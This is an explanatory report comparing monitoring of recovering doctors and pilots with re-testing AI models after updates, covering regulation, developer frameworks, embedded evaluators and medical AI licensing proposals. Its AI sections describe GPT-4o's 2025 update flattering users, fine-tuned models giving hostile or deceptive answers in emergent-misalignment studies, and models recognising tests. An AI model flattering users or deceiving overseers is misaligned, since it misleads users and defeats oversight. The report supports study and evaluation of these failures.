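The study's best-known result is that 81 per cent of doctors had no positive test during monitoring, but that figure excludes everyone who failed the programme or moved away.

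| Doctors included | No positive test | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the contract or had it extended | 521 of 647 | 81% |
| Also counting those who failed to finish as unsuccessful | 521 of 802 | 65% |
| Also counting those who moved away as unsuccessful | 521 of 904 | 58% |

The lowest rate is probably too pessimistic. Of the 102 doctors who moved, 78 transferred to another state's programme, generally in good standing. The other 24 left without telling anyone, which McLellan and colleagues took as a sign that these doctors wanted to avoid monitoring. Some of the 155 who failed to finish had given up their licences because of age, money or illness rather than a relapse.

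The 16 programmes may have been better than average, because the researchers could use only those with good electronic records. Each programme's own staff collected the data under the researchers' supervision. Skipper worked for Alabama's physician programme.

*Prognosis for Emergency Physician with Substance Abuse Recovery*, *Psychiatrists With Substance Use Disorders* and *Anesthesiologists with substance use disorders* (2009) all divide the same 904 doctors by specialty, so these later papers add less evidence than three independent studies would. Studies of other groups give a wider range of results. *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions* reports that between 56 and 86 per cent of doctors stayed abstinent in 14 of them.

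### Where does the pilots' 85 per cent come from?

HIMS says it has returned more than 12,000 pilots to the cockpit since 1975. A 2013 summary reported that 85 to 90 per cent of pilots stayed abstinent, and a later one reported long-term abstinence in 85 per cent of 800 pilots who had had a problem with alcohol. Neither summary gives the length of follow-up.

The most detailed figures come from a 2021 HIMS seminar, which reported that 14 per cent of pilots had relapsed. In a review ordered by Congress, *Substance Misuse Programs in Commercial Aviation* (2023), the National Academies could not find out how HIMS defined or detected relapse. Examiners entered these pilots in the database between 2011 and 2021, so some had probably returned to flying only recently and had had little time to relapse.

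The relapse rate also leaves out 249 of the 1,510 pilots in the database. It covers only 1,261, roughly the number who had received a special issuance. If the other 249 never returned to flying and HIMS counted them as failures, its success rate would fall from 86 to 72 per cent. They may simply have been waiting for a decision, but the published figures do not include a reason for the omission.

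A National Academies committee wanted to check this but could not. HIMS refused repeated requests to give anonymous data to a single statistician and rejected an offer to let its own staff run the analysis. Pilots the committee invited to its public workshop talked to union representatives and airline managers and were then advised not to take part. More than 1,000 flight attendants but no more than 15 pilots answered the committee's call for their experiences. The pilots' union, which runs HIMS, acknowledged that its database was limited.

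A similar programme for flight attendants did share its data, but its success rate may be misleading. Only 211 of 990 cases had an answer about recovery a year after treatment, and in 97.6 per cent of those the flight attendant reported being in recovery. Depending on what happened in the other cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 21 to more than 99 per cent.

The committee concluded that it could not substantiate HIMS's claims of success. The claims may be true, but only HIMS can show that they are. In 2024 the FAA was still citing an 85 per cent success rate, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts HIMS Reform Petition For Review*.

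### Would they have recovered anyway?

Neither programme has a control group. McLellan and colleagues note that 40 to 60 per cent of patients relapse within six months of finishing ordinary addiction treatment. Doctors did much better, but they also had long residential treatment, a high income to return to and a career to lose, so monitoring may explain much or little of the difference.

The threat to their careers probably helps many people stay sober. It also gives anyone who relapses a strong reason to hide it, so the results depend on how well the tests work. Suppose a doctor drinks on one random day a month, alcohol shows up for only a day, and the PHP tests on two random days out of every 30. The chance of catching the doctor at least once in n months is:

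1 - (28/30)^n

The chance that testing will have detected a relapse is 56 per cent after one year and 98 per cent after five. One year of clean tests is therefore fairly weak evidence that someone has stopped drinking, but five years is strong evidence. Tests that detect alcohol for longer after a drink would find a relapse sooner.

Researchers could randomly assign doctors who have done well for two years to one of two testing schedules, provided the licensing board considered both safe. This would show how much of the monitoring is necessary, but not whether the whole programme works.

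### How free is the choice to take part?

Critics say, largely correctly, that doctors and pilots agree to these programmes only to save their careers. In the study of 904 doctors, a licensing board, hospital or other agency had formally ordered 55 per cent to enter. Families, colleagues or employers had pressed the rest to go, with an implied threat of formal action.

The best defence of these programmes is that nobody has a right to treat patients or fly passengers while addicted, and that the alternative is usually a disciplinary case. McLellan and colleagues add that coworkers would report fewer addicted doctors if punishment were the only result.

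This reply works well for people who are addicted, but much less well for someone who was misdiagnosed. That person must go through treatment for an illness they do not have, and any objection may look like denial. The danger is greater in aviation because the FAA defines dependence more broadly than psychiatrists' standard manual does. The National Academies accepted that public safety could justify some difference but recommended bringing the definitions closer.

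A second opinion would help only if the evaluator had nothing to gain from the result. Treatment cost the doctors in the study between about $5,000 and $40,000, so an evaluator who works for a treatment centre may have a financial reason to conclude that a doctor needs treatment. In 2014 North Carolina's state auditor found no proof of abuse in the state's programme, but said doctors had no fair way to dispute its evaluations. Treatment centres that received referrals had also helped pay for the programme's retreats.

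Pilots have limited options too, because the FAA has discretion over special issuance. Some have gone to court over other parts of the process. In 2022 United Airlines agreed to pay $305,000 to settle a federal discrimination case over a Buddhist pilot who objected to the religious content of Alcoholics Anonymous. In 2025 a jury awarded $513,000 in another lawsuit connected with HIMS.

The National Academies found some evidence that other support groups can work as well as Alcoholics Anonymous. They also wanted the length of treatment to depend on how ill a pilot is, instead of being a standard 30 days. In HIMS's defense, the National Academies acknowledged that specialists in addiction medicine recommend residential treatment for people in dangerous jobs.

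Six of the 802 doctors killed themselves while in a PHP. That is about 150 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly ten times the general American rate. Addiction greatly increases the risk of suicide, so these deaths do not show that the programmes caused harm, but they are a good reason to investigate how doctors experience an accusation or a failed test.

Other critics have thought the programmes too lenient. One closed after allegations that it monitored doctors poorly.

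### The people who never enroll

HIMS treats about 1.5 per cent of pilots, but by its own estimate 8 to 12 per cent have a substance use disorder. Some may get help privately. Others probably hide the problem, since HIMS requires access to all of a pilot's treatment records, which might reveal another disqualifying condition. Annual medical examinations also find few cases, identifying substance misuse in about 0.5 per cent of pilots, while screening in the general population usually finds it in more than 14 per cent.

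As with depression, persuading more pilots to come forward could matter more than a high success rate. Suppose 100 of an airline's 1,000 pilots have a substance use disorder. If 15 enter a strict programme and 85 per cent of them stay sober, about 13 pilots stay sober and 85 go untreated. A less intrusive programme that attracted 30 pilots and kept 70 per cent of them sober would have a lower success rate, but 21 pilots would stay sober.

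The National Academies suggested that the FAA try to attract more pilots by no longer requiring full treatment records unless there are signs of another disqualifying condition. They acknowledged that this change might have to wait until the FAA had dealt with any short-term risks.

### Authority that returns in stages

Both programmes return authority with conditions and monitor closely at first, then less as clean results accumulate. Pilots resume full duties as soon as they return, so only the supervision changes over time, whereas a medical board can also limit the work a doctor does.

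Medicine and aviation differ most after a relapse. A pilot has to stop flying at once, while a doctor may keep working under closer monitoring. The milder approach seems to have worked fairly well for doctors who stayed in the programme. Of the 126 who tested positive, 33 did so again. The records link ten of the 159 incidents to being on duty or on call and include one case of harm to a patient, though they would not include harm that nobody noticed. Stopping work immediately is safer in the short term and makes particular sense for a pilot, who could endanger everyone on board. But it makes a pilot less likely to admit to a relapse before a test finds it.

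Easing the conditions makes sense because high-risk people tend to relapse early, so a growing share of those who remain are at low risk. Suppose 30 of 100 returning pilots each have a 30 per cent chance of relapsing each year, the other 70 each have a 2 per cent chance, and tests catch every relapse.

| Clean years so far | Share of remaining pilots at high risk | Chance of relapse in the next year |
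|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% |
| 7 | 4% | 3% |
| 15 | Under 1% | 2% |

In this example, most of the benefit of monitoring comes in the first seven years. The risk never reaches zero, which is the FAA's best argument for monitoring pilots throughout their careers. But after 15 years the FAA would be monitoring people who are nearly all at low risk, and the prospect of lifelong monitoring may discourage others from coming forward.

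The group Pilots for HIMS Reform petitioned the FAA on 20 August 2026 for fixed monitoring periods, objective criteria for easing restrictions, independent review of disputed decisions and a route back to an unrestricted medical certificate. The FAA accepted the petition for review four days later, which does not commit it to changing any rules.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general has also been auditing the FAA's oversight of HIMS since March 2026, according to AVweb. If the auditors can get the records that the National Academies could not, they could work out how many of the pilots who entered the programme are still sober and flying.

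## When is an AI system re-checked after an update or retraining?

Doctors and pilots change slowly, so much of the argument about re-checking them is about how often to do it. An AI developer, however, can replace a model overnight and keep selling it under the same name. Anyone who relied on tests of the old version then needs to know whether anything important has changed, and sometimes even the developer doesn't know.

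### What can change in an AI system

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains many numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Developers set the weights by training the model on huge amounts of text. They can adjust the weights later through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or through reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's answers and make high-scoring ones more likely.

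A system can also behave differently even when its weights stay the same. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A business can connect the model to a tool such as a payment system, so that an error that once produced only a bad paragraph can send money to the wrong person. Developers can loosen or tighten safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Conditions outside the system can also change, for instance when attackers find a new way past the filters.

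### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

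| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Experts trying the model by hand | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |

None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company trusted the good scores and the user trial over the experts' unease. But the trial, like the new reward, measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

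OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to block releases over problems with personality, honesty or reliability, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous.

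### A little training with wide effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

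Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by having models complete 240 unfinished sentences. One began with a person whose trust had been betrayed. The model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about hunting the betrayer down with a gun after training on insecure code.

They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 other models, only two became significantly worse in both of two training runs, and three did so in just one. The two runs differed only in their random starting point. A developer who repeats an approved training procedure can therefore get a model that behaves differently, and needs to test the model itself.

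The timing of a test also matters. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the eighth of 40 training steps and still behaved normally elsewhere. The wider problem appeared only with more training. Across the affected runs, stopping early avoided it while preserving an average of 93 per cent of the skill. This helps developers who test versions saved during training, but it also means that a test of one version is weak evidence about a version saved slightly later.

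Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on seemingly minor details of the training data. A few good examples appeared to correct a misbehaving model almost at once, but much of the improvement came from differences in answer length. This weakens the claim that narrow training reliably corrupts a model. But it doesn't make updates easier to regulate, because people writing rules are unlikely to consider a detail like answer length.

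*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured several kinds of bad behaviour separately. Deception rose most consistently, but the pattern varied between models, and a single overall score could hide those differences. The experiments used only one training run for each combination of model and data, a real limitation because results can vary a lot between runs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later produce misaligned answers, which may offer a way to target tests better.

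Ordinary updates deserve some testing too, even though few businesses would deliberately train a model on flawed code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5 per cent in some models.

### When does a change count in Europe?

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change it did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

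A few of these systems also have a certificate that expires, similar to a pilot's. When an outside body assesses a system, its certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. But most providers of systems for the listed high-risk uses may do their own assessments, which have no end date.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Like the American internists with lifelong certificates, the oldest systems will face the lightest requirements. Providers may have a reason to put off improving these systems,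 since a significant design change would end the exemption.

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a business that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification.

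The insecure-code experiment shows how high this threshold is. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples. If each averaged 500 tokens, or fragments of words, the total would be 2.7 million tokens, compared with roughly 15 trillion in DeepSeek's original training. Computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the threshold is nearly two million times the computing power used for the fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuning lowered the model's alignment score by 3 to 4.5 points out of ten, compared with training on secure code.

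The Commission had a sensible reason to set a high threshold, since thousands of small firms fine-tune models and most do no harm. But the computing power used to change a model is a poor guide to what the change did.

Developers of the most powerful models accept broader triggers for review if they sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. They commit to updating their safety report when new training, tools or uses materially change the risk, after serious incidents, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

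### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more practical way to handle frequent updates. Normally a manufacturer needs a new FDA review before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The plan lists the changes they expect to make, how they will carry out and test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review.

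In an invented example, a company makes software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. The software's plan allows the company to retrain it to read images from a new brand of scanner. The company must test each new version on 1,000 scans that it never uses for training, 200 of which show bleeding. The current version finds 184 of the 200 and raises 80 false alarms. A new version must find at least as many bleeds with no more false alarms, including at least 36 of the 40 bleeds recorded on the new scanner.

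| | Required | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, all scanners (of 200) | 184 or more | 188 | 187 |
| Bleeds found, new scanner (of 40) | 36 or more | 34 | 37 |
| False alarms (of 800) | 80 or fewer | 72 | 76 |
| Result | | Keep the old version | Release |

The first attempt was better overall and would have passed a test based only on totals. The company can release the second attempt immediately, keep a record and tell hospitals what has changed. If the company later wanted the software to read children's scans, which the plan doesn't mention, it would need a new review.

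A plan like this depends heavily on the size of the test. A version that found, on average, only 85 per cent of bleeds on the new scanner would still have about a 26 per cent chance of finding 36 or more out of 40. If the company tried three such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 60 per cent. The FDA therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed, much as an airline needs a pilot's full record of checks.

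The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment. The FAA is more cautious. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and wants different ways of assuring the safety of each. According to *Static vs. Dynamic*, a commentary on the FAA's plans, the agency does not yet certify systems that keep learning.

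### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they judge for themselves whether a modified model needs a report. They must review those frameworks every year. All developers covered by the law must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

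New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An incident report may lead to a new test of the system, but it is not itself a test.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are yearly, a company can't avoid one by arguing that its latest update was too minor to count. But by the earlier formula, even a perfect yearly audit would take six months on average to find a harmful update that nothing else revealed. A short-lived update, such as the flattering one OpenAI released and withdrew within a week, could come and go between audits.

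### The developers' own triggers

The leading developers also have voluntary safety frameworks, mainly for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets capability thresholds for stronger protections. For example, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if they seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

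Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models as well as public ones and describes a review that takes place before staff start using a model internally. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of these reports.

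OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on what a model can do. It covers new frontier models, minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI (2026) still calls this framework the foundation of its approach, and has published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

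A capability trigger can work quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, showed big advances in coding and hacking over a few days in August. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" ability and said so publicly the next day, before releasing the model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The original 2024 version set a more precise aim of re-testing models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Those numbers were crude, but an outsider could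 check whether a company had kept to them, whereas it is much harder to show that a company has misjudged what counts as "meaningful".

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while staff use it inside the company, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined companies' most capable internal models. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a release.

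In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The six assessors use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

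| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Main subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Whether models try to undermine human control | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough |
| Main limit | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |

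METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, to look for problems that arise during training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These arrangements give outsiders much more evidence than before, but not always the freedom to share it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

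OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like" and that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

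### Which changes escape every trigger?

| Trigger | Where it applies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time elapsed | Illinois audits, Anthropic's Risk Reports, some EU certificates | Harm that happens before the next date |
| Size or kind of change | EU "substantial modification", EU one-third threshold, FDA, California | A small change with large effects |
| Capability gain | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Worse behaviour from a model that is no more capable |
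| Incident | California, New York, EU Code of Practice | Harm that nobody notices or that is too minor to report |

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably set off almost none of these triggers today, because it made the model more flattering without making it more capable. California's law focuses on catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and a yearly audit would come too late. The main protection is OpenAI's own promise to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release.

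Changes that customers make to an AI system are even easier to miss. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on a few thousand old customer emails, rewrites its instructions and lets it issue refunds. The shop has used far too little computing power to become a provider under EU law, the use is not high-risk, and the model has gained no dangerous capability. If the model starts misleading shoppers about their rights, no re-evaluation rule described here would have required anyone to test it first, though the shop might face penalties under consumer law afterwards.

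Small declines can also add up over many updates. Suppose a developer runs a full assessment only when a model's honesty score falls more than five points below the previous version's. Six updates that each lowered the score by two points would lower it by 12 in total without triggering an assessment. If the developer instead compared each update with the last fully assessed version, which would take almost no extra work, the third update would trigger one.

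### Who can withdraw a model?

Developers can withdraw an update fastest, and they need no legal grounds. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o because it disliked how the new one behaved. Developers can also hold a model back. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The delay is six weeks, and Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026). The pause is voluntary, and nobody outside the company could stop Anthropic from reversing the decision.

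| Who | What they can do | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withdraw or delay any model it hosts | Its own judgement |
| European Commission | Require a general-purpose model's provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Breach of the Act, or serious systemic risk |
| National authorities in the EU | Order a high-risk system off the market | Breach of the Act, or a risk to health, safety or rights |
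| FDA | Order a recall of a medical device | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| California and New York | Seek fines | Breach of the state's law |

The embedded assessors are missing from this table because they can only publish their findings or complain to the company's leaders and board. The two state laws also provide no penalty beyond fines. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, a small amount for a company that meets the law's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue.

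No one can fully withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights. A regulator can tell the developer to stop distributing it, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running and fine-tuning their copies. The check before release is therefore the last one that can keep a dangerous version out of circulation.

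## Which lessons from pilots and doctors carry over to AI?

Some American health policy researchers want to license medical AI much as states license doctors, with supervised practice, a limited scope, regular renewal and the threat of revocation. Some of these safeguards would work better for software than for people, but others depend on facts about people that are not true of an AI model.

### Proposals to license AI like a doctor

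The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A language model can interpret a blood test, suggest a diagnosis and answer a patient's questions, so it fits badly into a system designed for tools that do one thing. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests licensing language models as practitioners.

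Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a plan for licensing medical AI models. A model would first pass AI board exams and then work under supervision in an accredited centre, like a doctor in residency. Its licence would list the tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow, as it does with a surgeon's privileges. Every year the model would take updated benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and a board would review its clinical results. The board could put the model on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would keep a public list of disciplined models.

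Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a stricter version in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that a model should have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. After a supervised period in a particular clinic, the model would get a licence for defined tasks there, renewable every one or two years. A new federal office would run the scheme, paid for by developers' fees.

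The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model state bill that would be much more generous to developers. It would license a company to treat patients through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, explains that a state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions of the bill in 2026 but did not pass them.

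The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' association, published its own framework in October 2026. It covers what an AI agent may do, in which situations and who is accountable, as reported by Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. The AMA also uses the word "licensure", but only for permission to do a defined clinical job. It rejects the idea of licensing AI as a physician, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

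| Proposal | What gets the licence | How to qualify | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | A model, for listed tasks | AI board exams, then supervised practice | Yearly benchmarks, with possible probation or revocation |
| Bergman and colleagues | A model, for defined tasks in one setting | Exam scores at or above the human median, then supervised practice | Renewal every one or two years |
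| Cicero Institute | A company | Provisional licence within 90 days | Full licence once the AI performs as well as a reasonably prudent human |
| AMA | One clinical function of an AI system | Evidence that it works | Continued good performance |

The 90-day deadline is the weakest part of the Cicero bill because it could lead a board as short-staffed as Georgia's to license an AI company without examining its product. Doctors have to prove their competence before they get a licence, however long the state takes.

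The other plans also leave big questions open. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, ask who would check a model for potential harms before it treats anyone, who would be liable for its errors, and whether a licensing board could develop the necessary expertise. The doubt about expertise is serious, since medical boards already struggle to investigate doctors. GMJ News' *AI in Medicine Needs Physician-Led Licensure, Not Just Technology Standards* (2026) favours putting physicians in charge. Physicians know what safe treatment looks like, but they would also be judging a competitor.

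Licensing also works partly because people fear losing their licences. Doctors with addictions have a strong reason to stay sober if a relapse could end their careers. Bihorac points out that a licensing board can discipline a doctor and ask for an explanation, whereas the Cicero bill would license a company while software makes the decisions. Revoking the licence would punish only the company, so the threat of revocation would work only if the company had enough to lose.

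### What does a supervised trial measure?

A supervised trial can make a model look safer than it is. If a clinician corrects the model's mistakes, the patients' results show how well the two work together, not how well the model would work alone.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah bill, posted on 24 November, that would divide clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician has decided. A directive system acts before a clinician reviews the case, but follows an approved protocol. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. A model's excellent record as an assistive system does not show that it can work autonomously.

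Supervision could also make a good model look worse. According to Medical Economics, Emanuel, who had co-written the April proposal, argued with three co-authors in August 2026 that once AI is consistently better than doctors, doctors who try to correct it will probably add errors. One co-author, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies.

Hospitals can avoid both problems by recording the model's answer before the clinician sees it, then judging that answer separately. Law professor Nicholson Price similarly wants tests with minimal clinician oversight, followed by spot checks on random samples of real cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

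### Updates matter more than the calendar

Pilots get worse at navigating by radio beacon when they stop doing it. A model with fixed weights does not lose skills through disuse, so the research on skill decay gives no reason to make its authorization expire.

An AI model's knowledge does go out of date. If a prescribing guideline changes after the model is trained, the model may keep recommending the old drug until its developer updates it or gives it the new guideline to consult. But that is a reason to test the model when the guideline changes, rather than wait for its next annual check, which could be months away.

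Updates make testing much more urgent. Suppose a developer updates a model every month, one update introduces a lasting fault, and each check has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching it. On average, the fault would last nine months with yearly checks, but about a week with a check before every release, because four out of five faults would never reach a patient. The annual benchmarks that Bressman and colleagues propose would therefore be too slow on their own.

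A hospital can also create a new risk by using the same model on a different kind of patient. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a lesson that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results elsewhere. This is a strong argument for giving AI an equivalent of hospital privileges as well as licences.

More testing also has drawbacks. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, warns that poorly targeted rules could delay life-saving devices and penalise variation that doesn't harm patients. If a full assessment took three months, a developer might put off correcting a known error.

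If an update makes a model worse, the developer can often restore the previous version within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Medical boards have no equivalent remedy for a surgeon whose skills have declined. The old version may lack a recent drug warning or a defence against a new attack, however, so hospitals need to know what they lose by going back.

### When every copy has the same fault

If one surgeon makes a serious mistake, the hospital has little reason to suspect the others. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a fault in one clinic's copy is probably in all of them. In this respect a model is more like a type of aircraft than a pilot. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, without waiting for each aeroplane to show the same problem.

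Suppose a doctor sees 4,400 patients a year and makes one serious error in every 10,000 cases, or about one every two years and three months. A model with the same error rate that handled a million cases a day would make 100 serious errors a day. Patients in general would be no worse off than with such doctors. But the model's errors might all fall on the same kind of patient, such as people with a rare drug allergy, and continue until someone noticed the pattern.

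It also has advantages that copies of a model share the same weights. One correction can fix every copy, while retraining a surgeon helps only that surgeon's patients. Most surgeons do too few operations for their results to be a reliable measure of their skill, but a hospital regulator could pool a model's results from hundreds of clinics.

A second copy of an AI model is a poor substitute for a second pilot, because it will tend to make the same mistakes. Even a different model may not be independent enough. In *BrainBench* (2026), all eight models got the same three of 100 commonsense questions wrong in every run. The models came from only two families, Claude and GPT, and newer ones may do better. Still, a hospital that wants one AI system to check another should first measure how often both fail on the same case.

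### Re-testing is cheap, but a good score can mislead

A pilot's check requires a simulator, an examiner and a day of the pilot's time, while a developer can rerun thousands of test questions on a model overnight. Testing how a model performs in a real hospital is much more expensive, and Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) notes that some hospitals cannot afford it.

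Rerunning old questions can also inflate a model's score, because the model may have seen them in training, so AI examiners would need new questions every time. Yale keeps its tests for older doctors secret for a similar reason. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found signs that models had seen 13.8 per cent of its questions in training. When the researchers reworded questions, the accuracy of six models fell by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 in law.

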